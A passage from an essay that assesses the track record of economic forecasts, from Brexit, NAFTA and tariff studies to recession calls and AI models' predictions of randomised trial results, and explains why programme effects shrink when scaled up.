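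Much of that difference came from railway deregulation, though people often credit trading with all of it. Deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations further east, which would have lowered costs under other rules too. The economists Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues found that in the first two years the plants missed much of the saving that trading could have brought. The programme's main benefit was also unexpected, because Congress had acted mainly to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, but the cleaner air did far more for people's health.

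California opened a competitive wholesale market for electricity in 1998, and its politicians promised lower bills. In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices soared. Utilities had to buy at those prices but sell to most households at frozen rates. The state had rolling blackouts in 2001, and its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy.

This was a failure of market design that some economists foresaw. Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell had simulated the market before the crisis and warned that a few generating companies would be able to push up prices when demand was high. With Frank Wolak, they later attributed 59% of the rise in wholesale spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to this kind of market power. Their simulation did not predict the timing, which depended on a dry year for hydroelectric dams, expensive natural gas and growing demand across the western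 states.

Forecasts for road charges have a better record, probably because the charges change one price and little else. Stockholm began a seven-month trial in January 2006, and traffic across the boundary of the charging zone fell by about a fifth. Jonas Eliasson, who had worked on the scheme, and his colleagues later compared the forecasts with the results. They concluded that the traffic model had been accurate enough to design the charge and had done considerably better than experts' unaided judgement. The model's main failure was that it greatly underestimated the fall in queuing, because it could not represent how a queue at one junction blocks the next. Most residents opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority of the city's voters backed it in a referendum in September 2006.

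In January 2025, New York started charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Figures released in January 2026 showed that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a slightly smaller drop than forecast, and that revenue was somewhat above the planned $500 million. The forecasters had first analysed a $15 charge due to start in June 2024, but the governor suspended it weeks before the start. Models that predict how drivers will respond to a charge cannot predict such political decisions.

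### Merger simulations

Competition authorities routinely need forecasts because they must decide whether to allow a merger before it happens. Suppose two companies make competing painkillers. If one raises its price, it loses some customers to the other. After a merger, the combined company keeps those customers, so a price rise costs it less. A merger simulation estimates how readily customers switch between brands, often with a logit model, and calculates the prices that would maximise profit after the merger.

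A standard simulation of a merger between close competitors always predicts higher prices unless the analyst adds cost savings, so getting the direction right is no great achievement. The useful part of the forecast is the size of the price change, and there the record is mixed. Pathak and Shi cite a study by Craig Peters of American airline mergers, in which simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices afterwards. They also cite Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken, who argue that simulated effects differ markedly from those that researchers measure after a merger.

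A prediction about a Swedish merger was more accurate. When two makers of painkillers merged in 2009, a simulation from the official investigation predicted that they would raise prices by 34%. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven found that prices rose by 42%, or 35% relative to a comparison group. The simulation was less accurate about individual companies. It predicted that the smaller of the two would raise its price by more, but both raised theirs by about the same percentage. A competitor outside the merger also raised its price by much more than predicted.

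## Forecasts for whole economies

A forecast of national output has to cover every market at once, whereas a merger simulation covers one market and a handful of companies. Most published forecasts of national output are unconditional.

### Recessions

An and colleagues studied 63 countries, which had 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which output fell as a recession. They compared each recession with the consensus forecast, the average of private forecasters' predictions for that country.

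| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Years called correctly | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 88.1% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 88.0% | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 92.6% | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 94.8% | 0.4 points |

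Someone who always said "no recession" would have been right in 88.3% of the years, slightly more often than the consensus forecast made the year before. Forecasters did better than this only between October and the following April, when a recession may already have begun. Their early warnings were somewhat informative, since recessions followed 5 of the 13 warnings they gave in April, while only 12% of all years were recession years. But a government that relied on these warnings would have missed nearly every recession.

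Forecasters seem to have improved. By April of the recession year, they had missed 45 of the 70 recessions before 2008 but only 24 of the 83 from 2008 onwards. However, 40 of those 83 were in 2009, when the financial crisis was already obvious by April.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes forecasts for almost every country, did about as badly as the private forecasters. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes an economist named Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a rich country's recession more than a few months ahead.

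An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, may fear for their reputations if they wrongly predict one, or may be slow to change their minds. They found some evidence that forecasters are slow to change their minds. When forecasters revised a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they typically moved it another third of a point in the same direction by the next October, so they could have made part of the second revision earlier. Forecasters also missed booms, so fear of giving bad news can't be the whole explanation. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

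Forecast errors can cancel out, so checking only the average error can reveal little wrong. *Systematic errors in growth expectations over the business cycle* (Dovern and Jannsen, 2017) cites research showing that Federal Reserve staff overestimate American growth in recessions and underestimate it in expansions.

In 2022 American forecasters made the opposite mistake. Most economists expected a recession in 2023, and in October 2022 Bloomberg Economics used a model to put the chance of one within a year at 100%. But output grew 2.5% to 3% in 2023, and there was no recession in 2024 either.

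Part of the case for a recession was the *yield curve*, which compares the interest on short-term and long-term government debt. Short-term debt usually pays less, and for half a century every American recession had come after a period when it paid more. Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* notes that this warning had lasted 589 days without a recession, although forecasters often say that one is inevitable within 12 months. The warning had looked reliable because it had preceded a handful of recessions, but the yield curve is a poor guide to growth in general. According to Econbrowser's *Structural Breaks in the Term Spread-GDP Growth Relationship*, a simple rule based on it explained only about 4% of the variation in year-ahead growth between 1984 and 2023.

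Banks and consultancies have done no better in their outlooks for investors. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that 16% named the event that later moved markets. This is a hard test. Mouynes also runs her own advisory firm, but a second researcher scored every outlook independently.

### Inflation

Each December, Federal Reserve policymakers publish inflation projections. The table compares their middle projection for the next year with a "no change" rule, which repeats their estimate for the year just ending.

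| Year | Fed projection | "No change" | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5.5–6% |
| 2022 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 5.5–6% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 5.6% | just under 3% |

Neither method predicted the surge in inflation in 2021. For 2022 the naive rule was nearly right, while the policymakers expected inflation to fade by itself. They did much better for 2023, after raising interest rates sharply. Three years are too few to show which method is better, but in 2001 the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared the two approaches over a longer period. They found that for about 15 years, models that predicted inflation from unemployment had not beaten the assumption that next year's inflation would equal last year's.

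Beyond a year, the Fed's projections are almost no help in predicting inflation. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, show that the middle projections for two and three years ahead are always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They conclude that the projections reflect where policymakers want inflation to go.

This is a little unfair to the Fed, which asks each policymaker to make projections on the assumption that it will set interest rates appropriately. A policymaker who expected to miss the inflation target would presumably choose a different interest rate. If a central bank kept inflation at 2% apart from random shocks, nobody could do better than to forecast 2% every time. Forecasters can therefore show no skill two years ahead because policy is working, as well as because they are ignorant, although the surge in inflation in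 2021–22 shows that the Fed's control is far from perfect.

The same episode also produced a conditional forecast that failed. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had warned early in 2021 that government spending might set off inflation. In June 2022 he said that containing it would take about five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. By the end of 2023 the Fed's preferred measure of inflation was below 3%, and unemployment was still under 4%.

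### The NAFTA models

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994. Economists forecast its effects with *applied general equilibrium models*, which represent whole economies industry by industry. Companies combine labour, capital and each other's products, households spend what they earn, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The modeller sets the model's numbers so that it reproduces one year's real data, then cuts the tariffs in the model and calculates the new pattern of trade. These models include the price changes that small trials leave out.

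Kehoe and Kehoe, in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the forecasts of four teams. The teams predicted gains of 2% to 5% of national output for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States, and a negligible amount for Canada.

Timothy Kehoe later checked three of the most prominent models against actual trade and found, in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003), that they had "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade within North America. They also predicted poorly which industries would be most affected. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) reports that the predicted and actual changes were often negatively correlated, meaning that trade tended to grow less in the industries where the models predicted more growth.

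These three economists tested whether newer models had improved. They applied the standard model that many governments now use to four later agreements, such as the one between the United States and Australia, and compared its predictions with the growth of trade in each direction between 2002 and 2015. The average correlation between predictions and results was zero, where 1 would mean that they lined up perfectly. The correlations ranged from −0.36 for Chinese exports to New Zealand to 0.27 for American exports to Australia.

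A much simpler rule did better in all eight cases, with an average correlation of 0.49. It predicts that trade will grow most in industries where many products were traded only in small amounts before the agreement. The standard models tend to miss this growth because they scale existing trade up or down.

The test has a weakness because it compares a conditional forecast with all changes in trade, whatever their cause. Petroleum, for example, rose from 1.9% to 33.6% of American exports to Chile, mostly because of new drilling methods. Kehoe and his co-authors removed that case and one other, but they had no estimate of what trade would have been without the agreements. The same problem affected the simple rule, which still did better. But trade in barely traded products also tends to grow fast when economies boom without any agreement, so the rule may not be measuring the effect of lower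 tariffs.

The forecasts of overall gains are harder to check. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro later put the gain at about 1.3% for Mexico and 0.08% for the United States, with a tiny loss for Canada. These estimates support the forecasters' ranking and their figure for the United States, but not their figure for Mexico. But Caliendo and Parro also used a trade model, so their estimates can't confirm the forecasts as observed outcomes would.

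Models of this type have succeeded elsewhere. Kehoe and other economists used one to predict the effects of a tax reform in Spain, and a later comparison found that the predictions did well overall. In a speech summarised by the Dallas Fed, Kehoe concluded that the models can do a good job and that international trade is the part economists don't understand well.

### Brexit

In May 2016, a month before Britain voted on leaving the European Union, its finance ministry published a forecast titled *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost*. The ministry predicted that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession and make output 3.6% lower after two years than if Britain stayed.

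There was no recession, and employment rose. The forecast for the pound was close, as the ministry expected it to fall by 12% and it fell by 13% in the first year. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017) points to two assumptions that did not hold. The ministry assumed that the government would give formal notice of leaving at once, but the government waited until March 2017. The ministry also left out any response by the Bank of England, which halved its interest rate to 0.25%, offered banks cheap funding that could support £100 billion of lending, and bought more bonds.

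Britain avoided a recession, but the vote may still have reduced output, because the economy might otherwise have grown faster. A team led by Benjamin Born estimated that by 2018 the vote had reduced output by 1.7% to 2.5%. The ministry's short-term forecast of a 3.6% loss was therefore too high, but across most of that range it was closer than a forecast of no effect would have been.

#### Why the long-run forecasts differed

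Economists also forecast the loss over about 15 years. The table gives their estimates for leaving with a trade agreement, which is roughly what Britain did.

| Forecaster | Change in output compared with staying |
|---|---|
| Centre for Economic Performance | −7.9% |
| UK Treasury | −6.2% |
| OECD | −2.7% to −7.7% |
| National Institute of Economic and Social Research | −2.1% |
| Oxford Economics | −2.0% |
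| PwC | −1.2% |

Much of the spread came from one assumption about how far productivity falls when a country trades less. The Treasury used a gravity model of trade to estimate that an agreement would leave trade 14% to 19% lower than under membership. It then assumed that each 10% fall in trade would cut productivity by 2% to 3%. The Centre for Economic Performance assumed 5% to 7.5%. The National Institute left this effect out of its main forecast because it was hard to model for Britain. When the institute added an effect of similar size to the Treasury's, its forecast for leaving without an agreement went from −3.2% to −7.8%.

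One group, Economists for Brexit, forecast a gain of 4%. It assumed that Britain could sell all its goods elsewhere at world prices, as if they were oil.

#### Estimating what would have happened

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated the loss in two ways. First they compared British output per person with that of 33 other countries, averaged in five different ways. One method, called a *synthetic control*, uses the mix of countries that best matched Britain before the vote. The United States made up 61% of that mix. By early 2025 Britain had fallen 6% to 10% behind these averages, and the researchers took 8% as their central figure.

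They also compared British firms with each other, using a survey they had started in 2016. After the vote, firms with more European customers, suppliers, staff or owners did worse than less exposed firms, allowing for how each was doing before. Adding up the differences implied a loss of about 6%. This method deals better with the pandemic, because the firms that suffered most from it were mostly not those with the closest ties to Europe. But the method assumes that Brexit did nothing to firms without such ties, so it leaves out effects that reached firms through the wider economy, such as lower spending by worried consumers.

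The economist Julian Jessop replied in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'* that the study is serious work but its estimate is almost entirely wrong. The estimate does depend on which countries Britain is compared with. America grew fast, so Britain looks worse against mixes that include a lot of America, and the gap is smallest against a mix weighted towards large nearby economies. But Brexit may have slowed those economies too, in which case that gap understates Brexit's effect on Britain.

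The choice of comparison matters for trade as well. British services exports have grown strongly since Brexit, which seems to contradict the gravity models unless that growth is compared with growth in other rich countries. Services trade grew quickly there too, according to the Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025). If British finance and transport had kept up with those countries, services exports would have been 11% higher, which is close to the shortfall the gravity models predicted.

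#### How accurate the forecasts were

Forecasts from around the time of the Brexit vote put the long-run loss to UK GDP at about 4% on average. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was already 4% to 6% in 2021 and reached 6% to 8% by 2025. They conclude that the forecasts were accurate over five years but too low over ten.

That is somewhat generous, since many of the forecasts were for about 2030. A forecaster who expected a 4% loss by then was wrong about the speed if the loss had already happened by 2021. The early losses also had different causes from those in most of the forecasts, so economists were partly right for the wrong reasons, as with McFadden's forecast for San Francisco's railway. Goods trade with Europe fell only when the new rules took effect in 2021, so until then the damage came mostly from uncertainty and the effort of preparing. About a quarter of finance directors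 were spending between one and five hours a week on Brexit, and nearly a tenth were spending six or more.

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, puts the damage from Brexit at 4%, as China Daily (2025) reported. This matches the average forecast from 2016 but only weakly confirms it, because the office got its figure mainly by averaging other economists' studies, many written before Britain left.

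### American tariffs

Suppose a foreign company charges $100 for a product and the US government imposes a 25% tariff. If the company keeps its price, the American importer pays $125 and bears the whole cost of the tariff. If the company cuts its price to $80, the importer still pays $100, including a $20 tariff, and the foreign company bears the whole cost. Either could happen in theory, because a country that buys as much as the United States may be able to make foreign sellers lower their prices.

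Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that foreign exporters did not lower their prices in response to the 2018 tariffs, so Americans paid the full tariff. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that the tariffs had cut American real income by $1.4 billion a month.

That finding served as a forecast for 2025, when the average tariff on American imports rose from 2.6% to 13%. The New York Fed's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026) found that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90% of the cost. KSL's *NY Fed report says Americans pay for almost all of Trump's tariffs* reports that their share was 94% up to August and 86% in November. The forecast of 100% was therefore a little high, but far more accurate than President Trump's claim that foreigners would pay.

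To estimate what import prices would have been without the tariffs, the researchers compared products that faced different tariff increases. Their method accounts for currency movements by giving each exporting country its own price trend, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *New York Fed*. The method can't detect a change that affects all of a country's products equally, but a separate check using exchange rates gave much the same answer. The method also leaves out the cost of switching suppliers. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* reports that China's share of American goods imports fell from 22% at the end of 2017 to 8% in September 2025.

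In *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) found that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. The share can be this low even if shops pass on every dollar of the tariff. If an importer buys a lamp for $10 and a shop sells it for $40, a 20% tariff adds $2, which is only 5% of the shop price. They also found that tariffs raise the prices of goods made in America, an effect most estimates largely miss. Fortune (2026) reports separate Federal Reserve research finding that the full effect of tariffs takes seven months to reach consumers.

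Forecasts of the tariffs' effect on the whole American economy were less successful. In early April 2025, after Trump announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected, the bank JPMorgan put the chance of a recession at 60%. Within a week he had suspended many of them, and there was no recession that year. Nobody can tell whether JPMorgan was wrong about the original tariffs, because most of them did not last long enough.

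### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut many Russian banks off from international payments. In April the IMF forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5% that year and by another 2.3% in 2023. Output fell by less than 1.5% in 2022, according to Russia's revised figures, and grew by around 4% in 2023.

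In *Russia's Economic Doomsayers Were Wrong. So Were the Optimists*, Shelin (2026) writes that most forecasters expected either collapse or stagnation. He concludes that nobody produced an accurate forecast between 2022 and 2026, and that analysts loyal to the government did no worse than independent ones. The outcome depended on how quickly Russian companies could find new suppliers and customers, and past data offered little guidance because nobody had imposed sanctions like these on an economy of that size.

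These were mostly forecasts of what would happen to Russia, not of what difference the sanctions would make. Before the invasion the IMF had expected growth of 2.8% in 2022, so output ended the year about 4% below that path. But the gap includes the effects of the war itself, which raised the price of Russia's oil and led the government to spend heavily on weapons. The Russian central bank also responded, doubling its interest rate to 20% within days and restricting the movement of money abroad, while European countries went on buying Russian gas for months. The missed forecasts show that economists could not predict how a large economy would adapt to a shock without a close precedent, but not that sanctions had little effect.

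### Two policies that economists recommended

Economists can be judged by the results of their advice as well as by their published forecasts. In the late 1970s and 1980s, theorists argued that inflation persists partly because people expect it. If workers and companies think the central bank will let prices rise, workers ask for higher wages and companies raise prices in advance. A central bank that could commit to low inflation would change those expectations.

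New Zealand put the idea into practice in 1990 with the first formal *inflation target*, a published rate that the central bank had to aim for. Its inflation had often been above 10% in the previous two decades, but fell below 2% by the end of 1991. Unemployment reached about 11% during the change. Canada, Britain, Sweden and many other countries soon adopted targets, and their inflation also fell.

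But inflation was falling almost everywhere in the 1990s. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had started higher there, and unusually high inflation tended to fall with or without a target. After allowing for this, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from targets. Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles later applied a similar method to emerging economies and found a benefit. The countries without targets may also have taken much of the same advice, since many made their central banks more independent or more determined to fight inflation. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of the formal target, and the theory behind it may deserve more credit than Ball and Sheridan's result suggests.

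Russia's move to a market economy is the most cited failure of economic advice. In January 1992 the government freed most prices, and within a few years it privatised thousands of state companies. Its advisers included Western economists such as Jeffrey Sachs and Andrei Shleifer. President Boris Yeltsin had told Russians that life would get worse for about six months and that the economy would stabilise by autumn 1992. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, and officially recorded output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998.

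Sachs argues that Russia did not really follow the advice. Western governments refused the large-scale aid he had asked for, and Russia's central bank soon began printing money to support failing companies. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, blamed the advice itself, because the reformers had privatised companies before the country had courts and regulators that could stop insiders from looting them. He contrasted Russia with China, which reformed gradually and grew fast. Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman replied that the official figures exaggerate the collapse, since much Soviet output was weapons and goods that nobody wanted. Shleifer was defending a programme he had worked on, but the point about the figures is fair.

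Comparisons with other countries help somewhat in judging between them. Poland freed its prices just as suddenly in 1990, also with advice from Sachs, and by 1996 its output was above the 1989 level. Ukraine reformed more slowly than Russia and lost even more output. Sudden reform was therefore neither enough to cause a collapse on Russia's scale nor necessary for one. But Russia is hard to compare with Poland, which had been outside the Soviet Union and had more private business to build on, or with China, which was a country of farmers in the 1970s. Thirty years later, economists still disagree about how Russia would have fared under a different plan, so the case can't count simply as a failed forecast. It does show that the reform's supporters badly misjudged what the Russian government could carry out.

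### Whether conditional forecasts do better

Defenders of economics say that it should be judged on conditional forecasts, which predict what a given change will do. The Brexit and NAFTA forecasts support them on the direction of an effect. Almost all the forecasters expected Brexit to reduce output, and the trade modellers correctly expected NAFTA to increase trade, whereas forecasters a year ahead of a recession nearly always expected growth. But recessions are harder to predict because forecasters have to guess which causes will appear. A new trade barrier is a known cause, and according to economic theory it will usually do harm.

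The advantage is much less clear for the size of an effect. The Brexit forecasts were more accurate than assuming no effect, and the 2018 tariff study was a good guide to what happened in 2025. But the NAFTA models predicted trade by industry less accurately than a simple rule did, and Summers's estimate of the unemployment needed to reduce inflation was far off. The tariff forecast was the most accurate, probably because it covered only who would pay the tax at the border and because researchers had measured the same thing seven years earlier.

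Conditional forecasts are also much harder to check. Different researchers put the loss from Brexit at 4%, 6% or 8%. The Centre for Economic Performance's 2016 forecast was almost exactly right if the loss is 8%, but off by a factor of two if it is 4%. Estimates from the same researchers can also change. In a revised summary of their paper, Bloom and colleagues cut the top of their range for lost investment from 18% to 13%.

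Policymakers' reactions also make forecasts hard to check. The British Treasury had a good reason to leave the Bank of England's response out of its forecast, since the bank needed to know how large a shock it might have to offset. But once the bank had acted, nobody could tell from the outcome whether the forecast had been right.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by rerunning the model afterwards with the policies that governments actually chose, much as Pathak and Shi reran their Boston forecast with the actual applicants. That helped a good deal in Boston, but Kehoe and colleagues report that for NAFTA, using the actual changes in tariffs on other countries' goods improved the predictions only slightly. The NAFTA forecasters' main mistake was in how they modelled trade.

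## From small trials to whole populations

Trade economists can test their models on only a handful of agreements. Randomised trials of smaller policies are far more common, and each one directly checks a conditional forecast. But a trial covers only some of the people a national policy would reach, so a government that wants to adopt the programme has to know how its effect will change once everybody takes part.

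### AI forecasts of trial results

Many economists register a trial before they run it by publishing a plan of what they will do and measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Eva Vivalt (2026) gave such plans to AI models and asked them to predict the results. The plans came from 36 papers and yielded 1,459 questions with numerical answers. One question was how much a change in an online shop's pricing would alter the share of visitors who bought something. The models could not search the internet, and Vivalt tested each one only on papers whose results came out after its training data ended.

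She measured the errors in *standard deviations*. A standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. If pupils' marks in a test average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, about two-thirds of pupils usually score between 40 and 80. A programme that adds 2 marks then has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. This unit puts effects on marks, wages and health on a single scale.

The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of the questions, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about one mark in the test above. Vivalt's benchmark, which predicted each paper's effect as the average of the effects in the other papers, had a median error of 0.082.

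Small errors are easy to achieve when most effects are small. If a programme's effect is 0.05, someone who predicts no effect will miss by only 0.05. So the model also has to beat a prediction of no effect. The table gives average squared errors, which count large misses more heavily.

| Method of forecasting | All 1,459 questions | The 862 most recent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | not eligible | 0.021 |
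| GPT-5.5, an older model | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Always "no effect" | 0.086 | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of predicting "no effect" every time. Some of the remaining error came from the trials, because chance in who gets the treatment shifts every result a little. Where Vivalt could estimate and subtract this chance error, the model's error was 62% lower than that of predicting "no effect".

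That is real skill, but an error of 0.053 can still matter. A programme that cuts reoffending from 30% to 27%, as in the earlier example, has an effect of about 0.065 standard deviations. A forecaster whose typical error is nearly that large often cannot tell such a programme from one that has no effect.

The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Each model gave a range that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. The researchers who forecast Boston's school choices estimated their uncertainty much less accurately.

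A few papers that the models predicted badly account for much of the total error. The sample also favours trials that are easy to predict, because Vivalt chose registrations with detailed descriptions and the models tended to do better with longer plans. She can't fully rule out that some results had leaked into the training data. But when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, the model still predicted the remaining papers better than their average did.

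*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) listed conditional forecasts among the things AI had yet to prove it could do, although it already matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander's example was how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Vivalt's paper, dated the next day, provides some of that evidence for changes that researchers can test in a trial. It doesn't help with his example, because nobody can assign election results at random.

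### Human forecasts

The comparison with human forecasters is indirect, because Vivalt did not put the same questions to people. The largest body of human forecasts comes from a website where researchers invite predictions of their results before announcing them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the site's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

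Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, examined predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists and found them no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often worse.

Both findings can be true. Suppose three programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and an expert predicts 6, 8 and 10. The expert has ranked them perfectly, but a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate for each programme. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which runs the website, reports that scaling forecasts down helps, as does averaging the forecasts of even a small group.

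A government would get much better predictions by averaging many experts' forecasts than by consulting one adviser. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 ways of motivating people would affect their effort at pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Research summarised by The Living Library found that a single expert picks the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, while the average of 30 experts picks it 86% of the time.

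*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, compared people and AI more directly, using an older model, GPT-4. The model simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, equalling or surpassing human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, notes that many of the experiments came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered their results. But like the expert's perfect ranking, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. Reading a message in a survey is also very different from living under a policy.

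### The same programme in different places

A government could also predict a programme's effects from earlier trials of it. Vivalt (2020) tested how accurate such predictions are, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers. She predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, larger than the AI models' errors on the 2026 trials.

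That comparison overstates the models' advantage, because effects in the older studies were larger, which made large errors more likely. When Vivalt scaled the older effects down to match the 862 recent questions, the average squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the talk *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt put the older finding more bluntly, saying that a prediction from past evaluations can be expected to miss by more than 100%. So if earlier trials of a school programme raised enrolment by 5 percentage points on average, a new trial could easily find no rise, or a rise of 10 points. Researchers would like to explain the differences by local conditions, such as how many children were already enrolled. But few programmes have even five good studies, and five results can't separate the influence of hundreds of local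 factors. These errors give a measure of how large Cartwright's problem of support factors is.

In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) studied job training in the United States with tax records on every American adult from 1999 to 2025. They used machine learning to predict what trainees would have earned without the training, checked the method against 37 randomised trials, and found it about as accurate as the trials themselves. They then applied it to places and years that no trial had covered. The effect on earnings varied substantially even within a single organisation's programme, which can work well in one city and badly in another. The programmes that placed more trainees in the industry they had trained for raised earnings most. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training, so he has an interest in their success,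 but the check against trials is demanding.

### Why effects shrink

Critics of trials say that national programmes usually do worse than their trials. If results only varied from place to place, a national programme would do better than its trial about as often as worse. In *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?*, Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe the critics' complaint that many programmes succeed in a trial and then fail at scale.

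Some of this shrinkage occurs because journals prefer striking results, so published estimates tend to overstate the true effect. Suppose a reworded tax letter raises payment by 2 percentage points, and many researchers test it in trials so small that each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. About one trial in ten will find a statistically significant benefit, and the average estimate in those trials will be about 7 points. If journals publish only those trials, a government that sends the letter to everyone will see a gain of about 2 points instead of the published 7, even though the letter's effect has not changed.

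Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured this problem for *nudges*, which are small changes to how people face a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler form. They obtained the records of two American organisations that design nudges for government, covering 126 trials and about 23 million people. The records included unpublished trials, so their average did not depend on which trials journals chose to publish. Nudges in these trials raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

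DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. So their comparison doesn't show that a given nudge loses five-sixths of its effect when a government adopts it. An increase of 1.4 points may be excellent value, since a reminder costs very little. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average, most guessed too high, but people who worked in nudge units were almost exactly right, probably because they had seen the disappointing trials that journals left out.

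The people in a trial may also be unusually easy to help. The company Opower sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and 111 trials tested the letters on 8.6 million households. The first ten were large randomised trials, which together gave more evidence than most policies ever get. But Hunt Allcott found that predictions based on them, even with detailed data on each household, substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites. The first energy companies to sign up tended to serve areas where people cared more about the environment, and they began with the customers who used the most energy and had the most to save.

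A programme can also lose its effect because a different organisation runs it. *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that pilots run by charities often show larger but less certain effects, and that expanded versions often do worse. The clearest case comes from Kenya, where a pilot had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. The government then decided to hire thousands of these teachers nationwide. Tessa Bold and colleagues arranged a trial within this reform, in which a charity employed the new teachers in some schools and the government employed them in others, on the same contract.

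Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's. The teachers' backgrounds explained little of the difference. Bold and colleagues point instead to delays in carrying out the programme and to political opposition, including from the teachers' union. The union wanted permanent jobs for the contract teachers, and the government eventually agreed. Teachers who expect their jobs to become permanent have less reason to work hard to get their contracts renewed. The pilot had correctly measured the effect of a short contract, but the government could not give its teachers the same incentive.

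An economist could have predicted some of this, because unions often resist cheaper labour and a large reform attracts opposition that a pilot is too small to provoke. But the prediction would have come from knowledge of Kenyan politics, not from the pilot's results.

### Jobs that would have gone to somebody else

Everything so far concerns the people who take part, but general-equilibrium effects reach other people too.

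Suppose a town offers job-search help to 100 unemployed people, and 10 of them find jobs that they would not have found without it. Six of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other residents, so the town gains only four. If the help costs £1,000 a person, each extra job costs £25,000, rather than the £10,000 suggested by the participants' results alone.

A trial inside the town can overstate the gain even more, because any harm to the comparison group adds to the measured effect. Suppose the comparison group also has 100 people, and 40 in each group would have found work without the programme. With it, 50 of the participants do. If the six people who lose out are outside the trial, researchers compare 50 with 40 and report a gain of 10. If all six are in the comparison group, only 34 of that group find work, and researchers report a gain of 16. The town's gain is 4 in both cases.

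Researchers can detect this by randomly assigning whole towns as well as individuals. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did so with a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible people to offer help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They could then compare people who were not offered help in towns with the programme to people in towns without it.

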